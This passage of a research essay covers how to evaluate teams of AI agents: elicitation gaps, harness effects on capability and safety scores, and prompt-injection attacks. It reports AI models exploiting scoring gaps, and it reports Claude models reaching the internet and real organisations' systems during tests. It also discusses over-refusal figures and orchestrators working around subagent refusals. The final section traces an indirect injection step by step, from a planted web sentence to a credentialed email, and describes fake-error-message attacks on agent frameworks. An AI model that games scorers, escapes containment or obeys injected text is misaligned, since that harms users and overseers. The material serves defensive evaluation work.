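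Experience narrows the search for a harness that works, and an adversary faces the same search. But the adversary can stop at the first harness that works, while an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability has to argue that no harness would work. Experience with one model may also mislead evaluators about the next. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic advises developers to drop the instructions they wrote to make earlier models check their work, because these make Claude Opus 5 check too much.

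Small shortfalls in several settings can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine settings, such as the tools, the reasoning mode and the prompt. If each setting preserves 95% of what the model could do, the nine together preserve only 63%. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, which the paper calls a simplification, since a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another.

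Harnesses also improve after a model's release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and 26 days later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Better management of context, memory, tools and subagents raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Anthropic's internal research test by nearly 15 points, according to AINews' *Claude Opus 4.5 sets new benchmark for coding agents and safety*. Even a developer that tests its own next product before release can't test what outsiders will build in the following year.

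Those outsiders can also combine models from several companies. Anthropic has tested mixed teams made from its own models. The blogger dave-engineer (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, describes a search test in which Opus directed Haiku, Sonnet or other copies of Opus. A developer can't run the same test with a competitor's unreleased model. And if a mixed team does well, it isn't obvious which model to hold responsible. One answer is to compare the best result with and without the new model. If O stands for the models that an adversary already has, the new model M contributes

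S*(M and O together) − S*(O alone)

A team could far exceed a threshold while this difference is close to zero, in which case withholding M would achieve little. Mixing models doesn't always raise the maximum. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every mixed centralized team scored below a team that used the stronger model throughout. An adversary may still mix models to save money, or because one refuses less often.

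Large runs are also expensive to test. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At the model's list price of $8 per million input tokens, one run would cost $8,000 before any output if each of 1,000 subagents read only a million tokens, though reusing stored input could lower the bill. Five attempts at each of 14 tasks would cost $560,000. An evaluator who can afford only five attempts at a task learns little if they all fail, because five failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

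Large runs are also hard to score. A scorer may accept a result that the agents reached in a way its designers didn't intend. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. With 1,000 agents, the evaluator has to check 1,000 histories for such shortcuts. The evaluator must also keep the agents contained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to three organizations' real systems.

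### How far extra budget moved a hacking score

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an adversary could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, for less than $36. The adversary gets no help from experts or stronger models, but it does get a clear signal of success when the agent finds a task's hidden flag. The agent used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and the 36 test tasks came from a competition for high-school students.

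Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more rounds of action within an attempt
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model search for a better workflow, which is part of the harness

The original agent solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt, the best method within the budget, raised the score to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. This method adds only one model call to each new attempt. Simply repeating attempts, as evaluators commonly do, therefore understated what a slightly more careful adversary could do.

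The comparison is between one attempt and several. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, two attempts at a 58% success rate would already reach 82%. The size of the gain is therefore unsurprising, but it still benefits an adversary who can retry. Reverse-engineering a program on one's own computer allows unlimited retries, while a login page may lock the account after several failures. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the adversary had only one attempt. An adversary limited to one attempt has to improve the agent beforehand, through fine-tuning or a better workflow, which usually takes more computing.

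Two of their other findings affect how an evaluator should read a score that has stopped rising. First, more rounds helped less than they might have because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. The plateau therefore came from the agent's behaviour in that harness, and a planner that interrupted the loop might have raised the score. Second, a model fine-tuned briefly on 33 successful runs beat the original at every number of attempts. Doubling the training improved single-attempt results on the development tasks but made the attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

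The experiment used one model, which is now old, on fairly easy tasks. Wei and colleagues left out multi-agent systems so that they could study how compute affects a single agent. The experiment is good evidence that small budgets can matter, but it doesn't measure what a team of agents would add.

### Three harnesses on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the same models on the same questions with different harnesses. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web search, working with files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question.

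The simplest harness was a single ReAct agent. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts with tools, and a rater reviewed progress. These three roles shared a record of the task, so their contexts were less separate than in a typical hierarchy. In the third harness, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy differences in percentage points. A software fault disrupted many attempts by the Claude models, and all but one of the columns exclude those attempts.

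| Model | Best minus worst harness, easier questions | Best minus worst harness, harder questions | The same, with disrupted attempts counted as wrong | Three roles minus ReAct, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 | +28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | +2 |

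On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a three-role harness. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have understated the model's score by a third. The choice of harness made little difference for GPT-5.5.

The 28-point figure probably overstates what organization contributes. It excludes the disrupted attempts, most of which were in the two structured harnesses, and this could inflate their scores if the fault tended to occur on hard questions. Counting those attempts as wrong gives 14 points, which is probably too low. The ReAct agent worked with a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. This difference doesn't affect the elicitation gap, since tools are part of the harness, but it means that Starace can't attribute the whole gain to planning or review. The two structured harnesses had the same tools, and Opus gained about as much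 from planning alone as from the three roles, so the separate rater may have added little.

The gain doesn't seem to come from using more tool calls or tokens. On the harder questions, the three-role agents averaged 8.8 tool calls and 3,100 output tokens per attempt, while the ReAct agents averaged 22.0 calls and 4,800 tokens. The three-role agents also recovered from tool errors more often, in 57% of the attempts that had one, compared with 38% for the ReAct agents. But Starace ran all five models with their reasoning modes off. A planning step might add less to a model that already reasons at length before acting, and most people would run these models that way on hard tasks.

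Other results suggest that harness effects of this size are not unusual. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. He also cites an evaluation by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking of systems stayed stable across harnesses but their absolute scores were hard to predict. A stable ranking is enough to choose the better of two models, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute score.

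### Whether the gap closes as models improve

A single-agent test may understate strong models less, because they already do alone what a weaker model needs a harness for. There is evidence for this view. Kim and colleagues' 45% rule supports it, though the rule is statistically weak. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between harnesses fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. An updated version of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports 83.73% for the best single agent on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and 86.57% for a multi-agent system, a difference of less than three points.

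Early measurements also found that improving a harness can bring only modest gains. METR (2024), a research organization that tests frontier models, ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools and had the agent choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two ready-made harnesses, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent. With a well-trained model, it seemed easier to lose performance through a bad harness than to gain much through an elaborate one. However, METR couldn't freely alter the model's weights, and it still expected substantial room for improvement.

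The shrinkage is partly arithmetic, because a system that scores 84% can gain at most 16 points. The multi-agent system gained only 2.84 points on BrowseComp, but that removed about a sixth of the single agent's errors. Anthropic corrected the two systems' scores slightly differently. It marked three suspect single-agent answers as wrong but reran 11 suspect multi-agent answers, 8 of which stayed correct. Rerunning the three single-agent answers could have narrowed the difference only to about 2.6 points.

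Tasks that strong models still often fail are a better test of the reply, and the evidence on teams from these tasks is mixed. On GAIA's harder questions, the gap didn't shrink with capability among the Claude models, and Opus, the strongest, had the largest gap. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, a team helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but made the newest models less accurate. On the Dante network, Claude Opus 4.6 captured as many flags by actual attacks without a team as with one. Because strong models sometimes gain from a team on hard tasks, evaluators can't assume that they won't.

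The evidence on budgets is clearer. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on two tests of writing exploits, Claude Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind it with six hours. Testing only at two hours would have made the two models look about equal. AISI also found that newer models kept making progress at budgets where GPT-4o had levelled off, so low-budget tests may understate what models can do by more as models improve.

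Long tasks also amplify small differences in reliability. If an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, and any failed step ends it, a model that is 90% reliable per step completes the attack 3% of the time. If a better harness raises reliability to 95%, the completion rate rises to 19%. A harness that helps only slightly on single steps can therefore make a large difference on the long tasks that safety thresholds often concern.

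### Guidance and company practice

METR (2024) published elicitation guidelines alongside its experiment, and they are among the most detailed public instructions for closing the gap. Under these guidelines, evaluators use the best available harness, with at least a command line, room to reason and some way of managing long contexts. They improve the agent on a set of development tasks, then run it on a separate set of test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

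| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does with it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Leaves it, after a serious attempt to fix it on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious or tries to fix it on the development tasks |

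The evaluator finally declares that no other team is likely to improve the score significantly, and that the safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to improve the score. It also suggests testing the evaluator's procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, to see whether the procedure brings out the ability without it.

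When METR's guidelines are applied to agent teams, their weak point is how they separate real failures from other failures. They list losing track of the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the context as real failures, so an evaluator may leave these in the final score, even though HPTSA's planner and separate contexts were meant to overcome them. The guidelines do tell evaluators to try a better harness on the development tasks first, and an evaluator who tests a team at that stage can avoid the problem. METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method.

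OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) described its test results as a lower bound, because more prompting, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out further abilities. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI counts refusals on some dual-use tests as successes, to calculate "a conservative upper bound on performance". That bound accounts only for refusals, so a task that the model tried and failed still counts as a failure, even if a team of agents could have done it.

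Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework for managing serious risks. The Code's safety chapter calls for signatories to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the scaffolding and tools expected in its use. In the terms used above, the evaluator's h₀ should be about as good as the best harness in A. A developer still has to judge who might misuse the model and what resources they have.

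Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a test result calls for action. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, and that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model stays the same. Their scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

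Recent system cards disclose some of the relevant evidence. The Astra card describes the model's critical cyber rating as a judgement of what it can do "with the right tools and access", which takes the harness into account. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro separately because computing in parallel could change the risk, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a machine-written digest that should be read with some caution. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 compare arrangements of agents on web search, but good results on that task don't establish how well the same arrangements would do at hacking or weapons research.

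Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 tests how well the model could run a covert influence campaign by using a version with reduced safety training, which removes refusals as a source of underestimation. The card also reports Anthropic's judgement that the model falls short of helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reached the same judgement about novel biological weapons for the later Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic needs to say what higher number would have changed its mind. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how large an elicitation gap would change the judgement.

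Academic papers often disclose even less about their test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off, a much simpler setting than the structure of a team of agents.

### A testing protocol

An evaluator can't find S* exactly, but can reduce the gap between it and the measured score and put a rough limit on what remains. The evidence above suggests starting with at least four runs on the same test tasks, after tuning on different tasks.

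| Run | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned single agent | b | The baseline |
| Team | b | The effect of organization alone |
| Tuned single agent | Several times b | The effect of spending alone |
| Team | Several times b | The strongest attack tested |

The evaluator should tune the single agent as much as the team, because otherwise the comparison mostly measures tuning effort. The evaluator should also state whether b means tokens, money or time. Only the highest of the four scores matters for the safety decision, but the other three help predict what will happen when prices fall or harnesses improve. If the budget allows only one extra run, Starace's results favour trying a second harness, which takes few resources and shows whether the score changes easily.

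Each run should produce a curve of score against cost. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the scores level off, and publishing evidence of the plateau. If the curve is still rising at the last data point, the evaluator should report the result as a lower bound. If it has levelled off, someone still needs to read the run records, because an agent stuck in a loop also produces a flat curve. The curve should use single attempts where a failed attack would alert the defender, and repeated attempts where the adversary can retry unnoticed.

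The decision then needs a margin for the harnesses that nobody tried. Let U be the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval around the highest score, m the safety margin and T the threshold. The evaluator clears the model only if

U + m < T

In the example with the 30% threshold, the single agent's interval runs up to 48%, so the model fails this rule even if no margin is added and no team is tested. A single agent that scored 21% would have to be tested on about 100 flaws for its upper limit to fall below 30%. With a margin of 10 points, it could exploit at most 12 of 100 flaws and still pass. The rule is harder to pass with a small test set, so developers have a reason to pay for larger ones.

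Choosing the margin m is partly guesswork, though past gaps on similar tasks offer some guidance. A 10-point margin would have covered METR's improvements to GPT-4 and the effect of the harness on GPT-5.5 in GAIA, but not the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions or the step from a single agent to HPTSA. The larger-budget team closes part of the gap before the margin applies, so m can be smaller than for a single-agent test. An evaluator can also record how much outsiders later improve on its scores and use those figures to set m for the next model.

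Because A grows after release, a result needs conditions under which it expires. Reasonable triggers for a new test are:

- the developer releases a product that gives the model more tools, longer runs or more subagents
- an outside team beats the published score by more than half the margin
- the price per token falls enough to double what the assumed adversary can buy
- another company releases a model that could fill a weak role in a team
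- the weights leak, or the developer opens the model to fine-tuning
- investigators find the model in a real attack that the tests had suggested was beyond it

The full protocol would take a lot of work to repeat every time. METR hoped a small, experienced team could carry out METR's level of elicitation within a month, and that elicitation did not include large agent teams. A less demanding routine is to rerun only the strongest combination on a sample of the tasks, then repeat the whole set if that combination's score has risen by more than chance would explain.

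## Whether a model's refusals and safe habits survive inside a team

The elicitation gap concerns capability, which is what a model can do. Disposition is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to write a fraudulent annual report but refuse whenever a user asks for one. Evaluators measure capability by looking for the highest score the model can reach with any harness, and disposition by counting how often it behaves well in situations like those it will face in use.

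A harness can make the same model refuse more often or less often, so a good refusal rate for a lone agent doesn't guarantee a good one for a team. A lone agent's capability score, by contrast, is normally a lower bound on the team's.

### Refusing a fragment

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to write a false annual report to deceive investors. The orchestrator reads the whole request and may well refuse it. If it doesn't, it divides the work into briefs, one of which asks a subagent to chart a column of revenue figures. This brief looks the same as an honest one, so the subagent has no evidence of the fraud. More refusal training would hardly help, because a subagent that refused this brief would also have to refuse honest requests for charts.

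The orchestrator's refusal therefore matters most, but it can fail too. The orchestrator may be a cheaper model with weaker safety training, or the user may split the job before submitting it. Rules can also get lost in handoffs to lower-level agents, as *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* showed.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal proof that two safe agents can form an unsafe team. Let cl(A) be everything an agent can eventually do if it starts with the set of capabilities A. Suppose one agent has only u₁, the other has only u₂, and a forbidden result f requires both. Then

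cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

For example, u₁ could be reading a confidential file, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the file. Agents that each pass a test for leaks can still leak the file together.

As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics isn't new, and security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. He has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for a company and has a provisional patent on a method for checking such systems. He found that 42.6% of recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks had steps that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests the structure behind the proof is common, but the figure doesn't measure how often the combinations are dangerous. The check is fast if the evaluator knows every rule for combining capabilities, which is unlikely for a general-purpose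 model.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also concludes that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Its main result applies even to a single agent. An agent might run a harmless program p and, if p ever finishes, run a dangerous program q. To predict whether the agent will run q, an evaluator must know whether p finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for every program and input. The result rules out a test that works for all agents, but evaluators may still be able to prove that a particular, restricted agent is safe. The result also does not show how often real agents behave badly.

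Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found experimentally, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, that people can cause harm by combining models that are each safe when tested separately. Spera's proof is consistent with this finding, but it concerns what agents can do together, not whether they would refuse.

### Six models in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much harnesses change safety scores, using 60,112 scored answers from six models. The questions came from four sources:

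- BBQ, which tests whether a model answers from stereotypes
- TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions
- a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model simply agrees with the user's opinions
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which together supplied 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse

Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. The first was a single ReAct agent with a few simple tools. In the second, a critic running the same model reviewed the draft answer, and the first agent could revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, is the closest to a hierarchy. The model split the question into sub-questions, workers answered them separately, and a final call received the original question along with the workers' answers and combined those answers.

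The table shows the share of safe answers, with the change in percentage points for each harness.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
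| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, the effects of ReAct and the critic fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) but barely affected Gemini and Llama.

The critic had a small effect on average, but larger effects in opposite directions on individual benchmarks. It raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6% and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 points. But on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A further experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions is responsible for this drop. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to look for bias. Mild prompts changed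 BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive prompts lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and models more often answered "unknown" when the passage gave the answer.

Map-reduce also had opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy test, Opus's rate of independent answers fell from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. This may be because Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions about twice as often as Llama's. When sub-questions repeated them, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so the explanation is tentative.

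### The harness or the question format

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, but the map-reduce harness usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. The workers therefore answered a different kind of question, which could lower the score even if the model's disposition stayed the same.

Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to test how much format matters. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 4.8 for BBQ, but 9.2 points lower for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

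In the same experiment, using several agents had almost no overall effect when a version of map-reduce gave every worker the full question. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right both with and without the harness, and got 837 open-ended answers right with it and 843 without it.

Gringras also put the answer options back into the original map-reduce harness and told workers to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200 on BBQ and TruthfulQA.

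| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The rest of the loss may come from splitting up the question or from the harness's prompts. Format alone doesn't explain the 60%, because models scored higher on open-ended versions of these two tests. The final call may have had trouble matching the workers' answers to options the workers had never seen. A small comparison using DeepSeek supports the idea that missing context is the main problem. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce harness lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers saw the original question lowered it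 by 4.

### What happened to refusals

On XSTest and OR-Bench, which test refusals directly, map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points. But three quarters of the requests are harmless, so a harness that makes models refuse fewer requests of every kind will tend to score better. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of harmless requests when asked directly and 37.1% with map-reduce, which is an improvement, but Llama's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

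Across the models, refusals of harmless requests fell by 13.7 points. The overall score rose by only 8.4 points, so refusals of harmful requests must have fallen by roughly 7 or 8 points. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would report that map-reduce had made the models safer.

These results are good evidence that safety scores don't transfer reliably from a single model to a team, but the effects may differ in size in commercial products. The harnesses were simple, with no web search or other outside tools, and the tests didn't cover hacking or weapons. Gringras is the sole author and built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

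The study also shows how much the scoring method can affect results. An earlier version identified refusals by keywords, and Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Teams with a hidden orchestrator

The same concern about keywords applies to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), which tests whether agents behave differently when they don't know that another agent is managing them. Each of the 365 runs used five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some teams had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries appeared as updates to team policy, and some had no leader. In half of the experimental conditions, every agent also received a long set of ethical instructions.

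In one task, an automated building manager made increasingly abusive demands, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the cold. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to each other or write private monologues. Fukui calculated a "dissociation index" for each team:

DI = z(share of actions that were private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

With the ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than teams with a visible leader (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55).

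The index measures only where agents wrote and which words they used, although its name suggests a psychological state. Much of the effect came from private writing. Hidden orchestrators used private monologue for 43.7% of their actions, compared with 21.5% for visible leaders. But hidden orchestrators had an obvious reason to speak less in public, because they were told in their prompt that members couldn't directly see their statements.

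This can't explain the whole effect, because the other members didn't receive that instruction. Under a hidden orchestrator, they used monologue for 11.2% of their actions, compared with 5.4% under a visible leader and 6.1% in teams with no leader. They may have been reacting to the unexplained policy updates. The "suppression" of protective behaviour in the title is also based on word counts. Under the ethical instructions, the reported averages imply that teams with a hidden orchestrator used about 6% fewer protective words than teams with a visible leader.

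In a second task, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, and every team found at least one. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss changes in how agents work. But the task was too easy to show whether a hidden orchestrator affects the output. The scoring was also weak, since all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors contained at least one of the keywords used to identify the errors.

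The main results come from one model, and no human checked whether the keywords measure what they are meant to measure. Fukui repeated the hidden-orchestrator condition nine times with less random sampling. The effect was in the same direction, but the interval ran from −0.28 to 1.89, so the result is inconclusive. A pilot with Llama 3.3 70B had only 26 runs, all on the specification review. The share of teams that found an error fell from 89% to 62% to 11% over three rounds. The pilot suggests that results from Sonnet may not apply to other models, but it doesn't test the effect of hiding the orchestrator. For now, the study is a good reason to record agents' private messages when testing a team, but it is weak evidence that hidden orchestrators are dangerous.

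### What an evaluator should record

An evaluator needs to record how each agent behaved and what the whole team produced, because one doesn't predict the other. Suppose a harmful job has five parts, and each subagent independently refuses its part 20% of the time. If any refusal stops the job, the team completes it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the orchestrator can give each refused part to one more subagent, the team completes the job 82% of the time (0.96⁵), even though each subagent still refuses 20% of the time.

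The evaluator should also record whether any agent saw enough to judge whether the job was harmful. This requires the exact text in each agent's context and a record of any options, warnings or rules that a handoff dropped. Gringras recommends checking which safety instructions reach each worker, though a worker may receive an instruction and not follow it. To estimate what an agent could have known, the evaluator can show a reviewer its context alongside the matching context from a similar but harmless job. If the reviewer can't tell which is which, the agent probably couldn't either.

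These records help locate the failure when a team completes a harmful job.

| What the records show | What failed | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator understood the job and delegated it | The orchestrator's disposition | Better safety training or a different model |
| A subagent understood the job and did its part | The subagent's disposition | The same, for the subagent |
| A subagent refused, and the orchestrator worked around it | The orchestration policy | A rule that a refusal stops the job until someone reviews it |
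| No agent saw enough to judge the job | The division of context | A reviewer that sees the original request and the combined result |

The evaluator should run harmless jobs through the same team, since a team can look safe by refusing too much, and should score refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. The evaluator should also report results for each model, because the same harness had opposite effects on Opus and Llama. If a user splits a job into separate requests before any agent sees it, even a reviewer inside the team may not see the whole job, and only the model's provider may be able to connect the requests.

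## How an attack enters and spreads through a deployed team of agents

An honest user's team of agents can be the target of an attack. The agents read many things that the user didn't write, and an attacker who controls any of that text can try to redirect them. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the attacker types the instruction to the agent. An indirect injection can reach an agent through a web page it opens, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's computer.

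### Entry points

| Entry point | Who can put text there | How long the text can have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and files | Anyone who can publish a page or send an attachment | Until the harness discards the reader's context |
| Tool outputs | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool, such as a customer filling in a form | The same |
| Shared memory | Any agent that can write to it, or anyone who can add a document | Until someone deletes it, possibly over many jobs |
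| Messages between agents | An agent that the attacker has already redirected | As long as the receiving agent keeps its history |
| Third-party agents | The other agent's owner, or an attacker who has redirected it | The length of the exchange, plus whatever either side saves |

An attacker's text can reach agents in many ways. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked teams through files, ordinary web pages and pages that contained only a picture of the text. They occasionally succeeded with a video in which they read the attack aloud. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, planted an instruction in a document that an agent could look up, in a form that a human reader wouldn't notice. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents had their own email accounts and a chat server, and people other than their owners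 could write to them through both.

A single agent can have all of these entry points except messages from teammates. Those messages matter because they connect agents that read untrusted material to agents that can do more damage.

### One instruction on its way to the orchestrator

A trust boundary is a point where information passes from a less trusted source to a part of the system with more authority. Suppose the orchestrator in the annual-report job can open the user's private files and send email with the user's credentials, while the Birch subagent can only search and read the web. An attacker adds a sentence to a page about Birch that presents an extra action, one the user never asked for, as necessary for getting the company's figures.

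1. The subagent opens the page, and the attacker's sentence crosses the first trust boundary, from a stranger's website into the context of an agent on the team. The subagent has no tool for the action, so it can do little harm by itself.
2. The subagent reports back, and the sentence may cross the second boundary, into the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator doesn't see the page, only a finding from its own subagent that a further step is necessary.
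3. The orchestrator chooses its next action. If it treats the step as part of the user's job, it calls a tool with the user's credentials. This is the third boundary, where text becomes an action. The email service checks the credentials, which are valid, and sends the message.
4. The orchestrator may also repeat the step in its briefs to the Alder and Cedar subagents, or save it in shared memory for later jobs.

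The subagent can pass on the attack without obeying it. If a page contains a demand for a further step, an accurate summary will include that demand. A subagent could therefore get a perfect score on a test of resistance to prompt injection and still pass on the attack. As in Spera's proof, one agent in the team can read and another can send.

### Why the orchestrator might obey

A language model receives the user's request, a web page and a subagent's report as tokens in one context, so instructions and data arrive in the same form. The harness can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but a model learns this only as a tendency. The model also has to read the page closely to do its job. Web browsers, by contrast, enforce a rule that limits what a script from one site can read from another, regardless of what the script contains.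 Triedman and colleagues argue that multi-agent systems have no adequate equivalent.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a term from Hardy (1988). A program is a confused deputy when it uses its permissions for the purposes of someone who lacks them. Triedman and colleagues apply the term to subagents, because the attacker exploits their standing as trusted members of the team. It also fits the orchestrator, which has the credentials.

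Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data in a subagent's report, such as Birch's revenue, from the metadata, such as progress updates and error messages. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next. If a subagent reports that a page won't load, a good orchestrator tries something else. This flexibility helps the team recover from real errors, but an attacker who can fake an error report can exploit it.

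An agent may also have reasons to trust a teammate more than a stranger. Its prompt often includes an instruction to carry out what another agent sends. A teammate's summary also removes signs that would make the original look suspicious, such as odd formatting or an unfamiliar web address. An orchestrator that questioned every report would have to redo the work it had delegated. Safety training may include fewer examples of hostile teammates than of hostile users, though this is a guess.

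### Attacks on three agent frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested teams built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly at their default settings. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent, including a fixed rotation, which made five setups in all. The user asked the team to look at a file or web page that contained planted text. This text imitated an error message and presented the attacker's code as part of finishing the job. For the main web attack, the researchers ran each pair of setup and model 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of two request wordings and three error message styles. They altered the code-executing agent to record a success instead of running the attacker's program.

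The table compares these attacks with runs in which the user openly asked for the malicious action. The ranges show the lowest and highest success rates among the setups.

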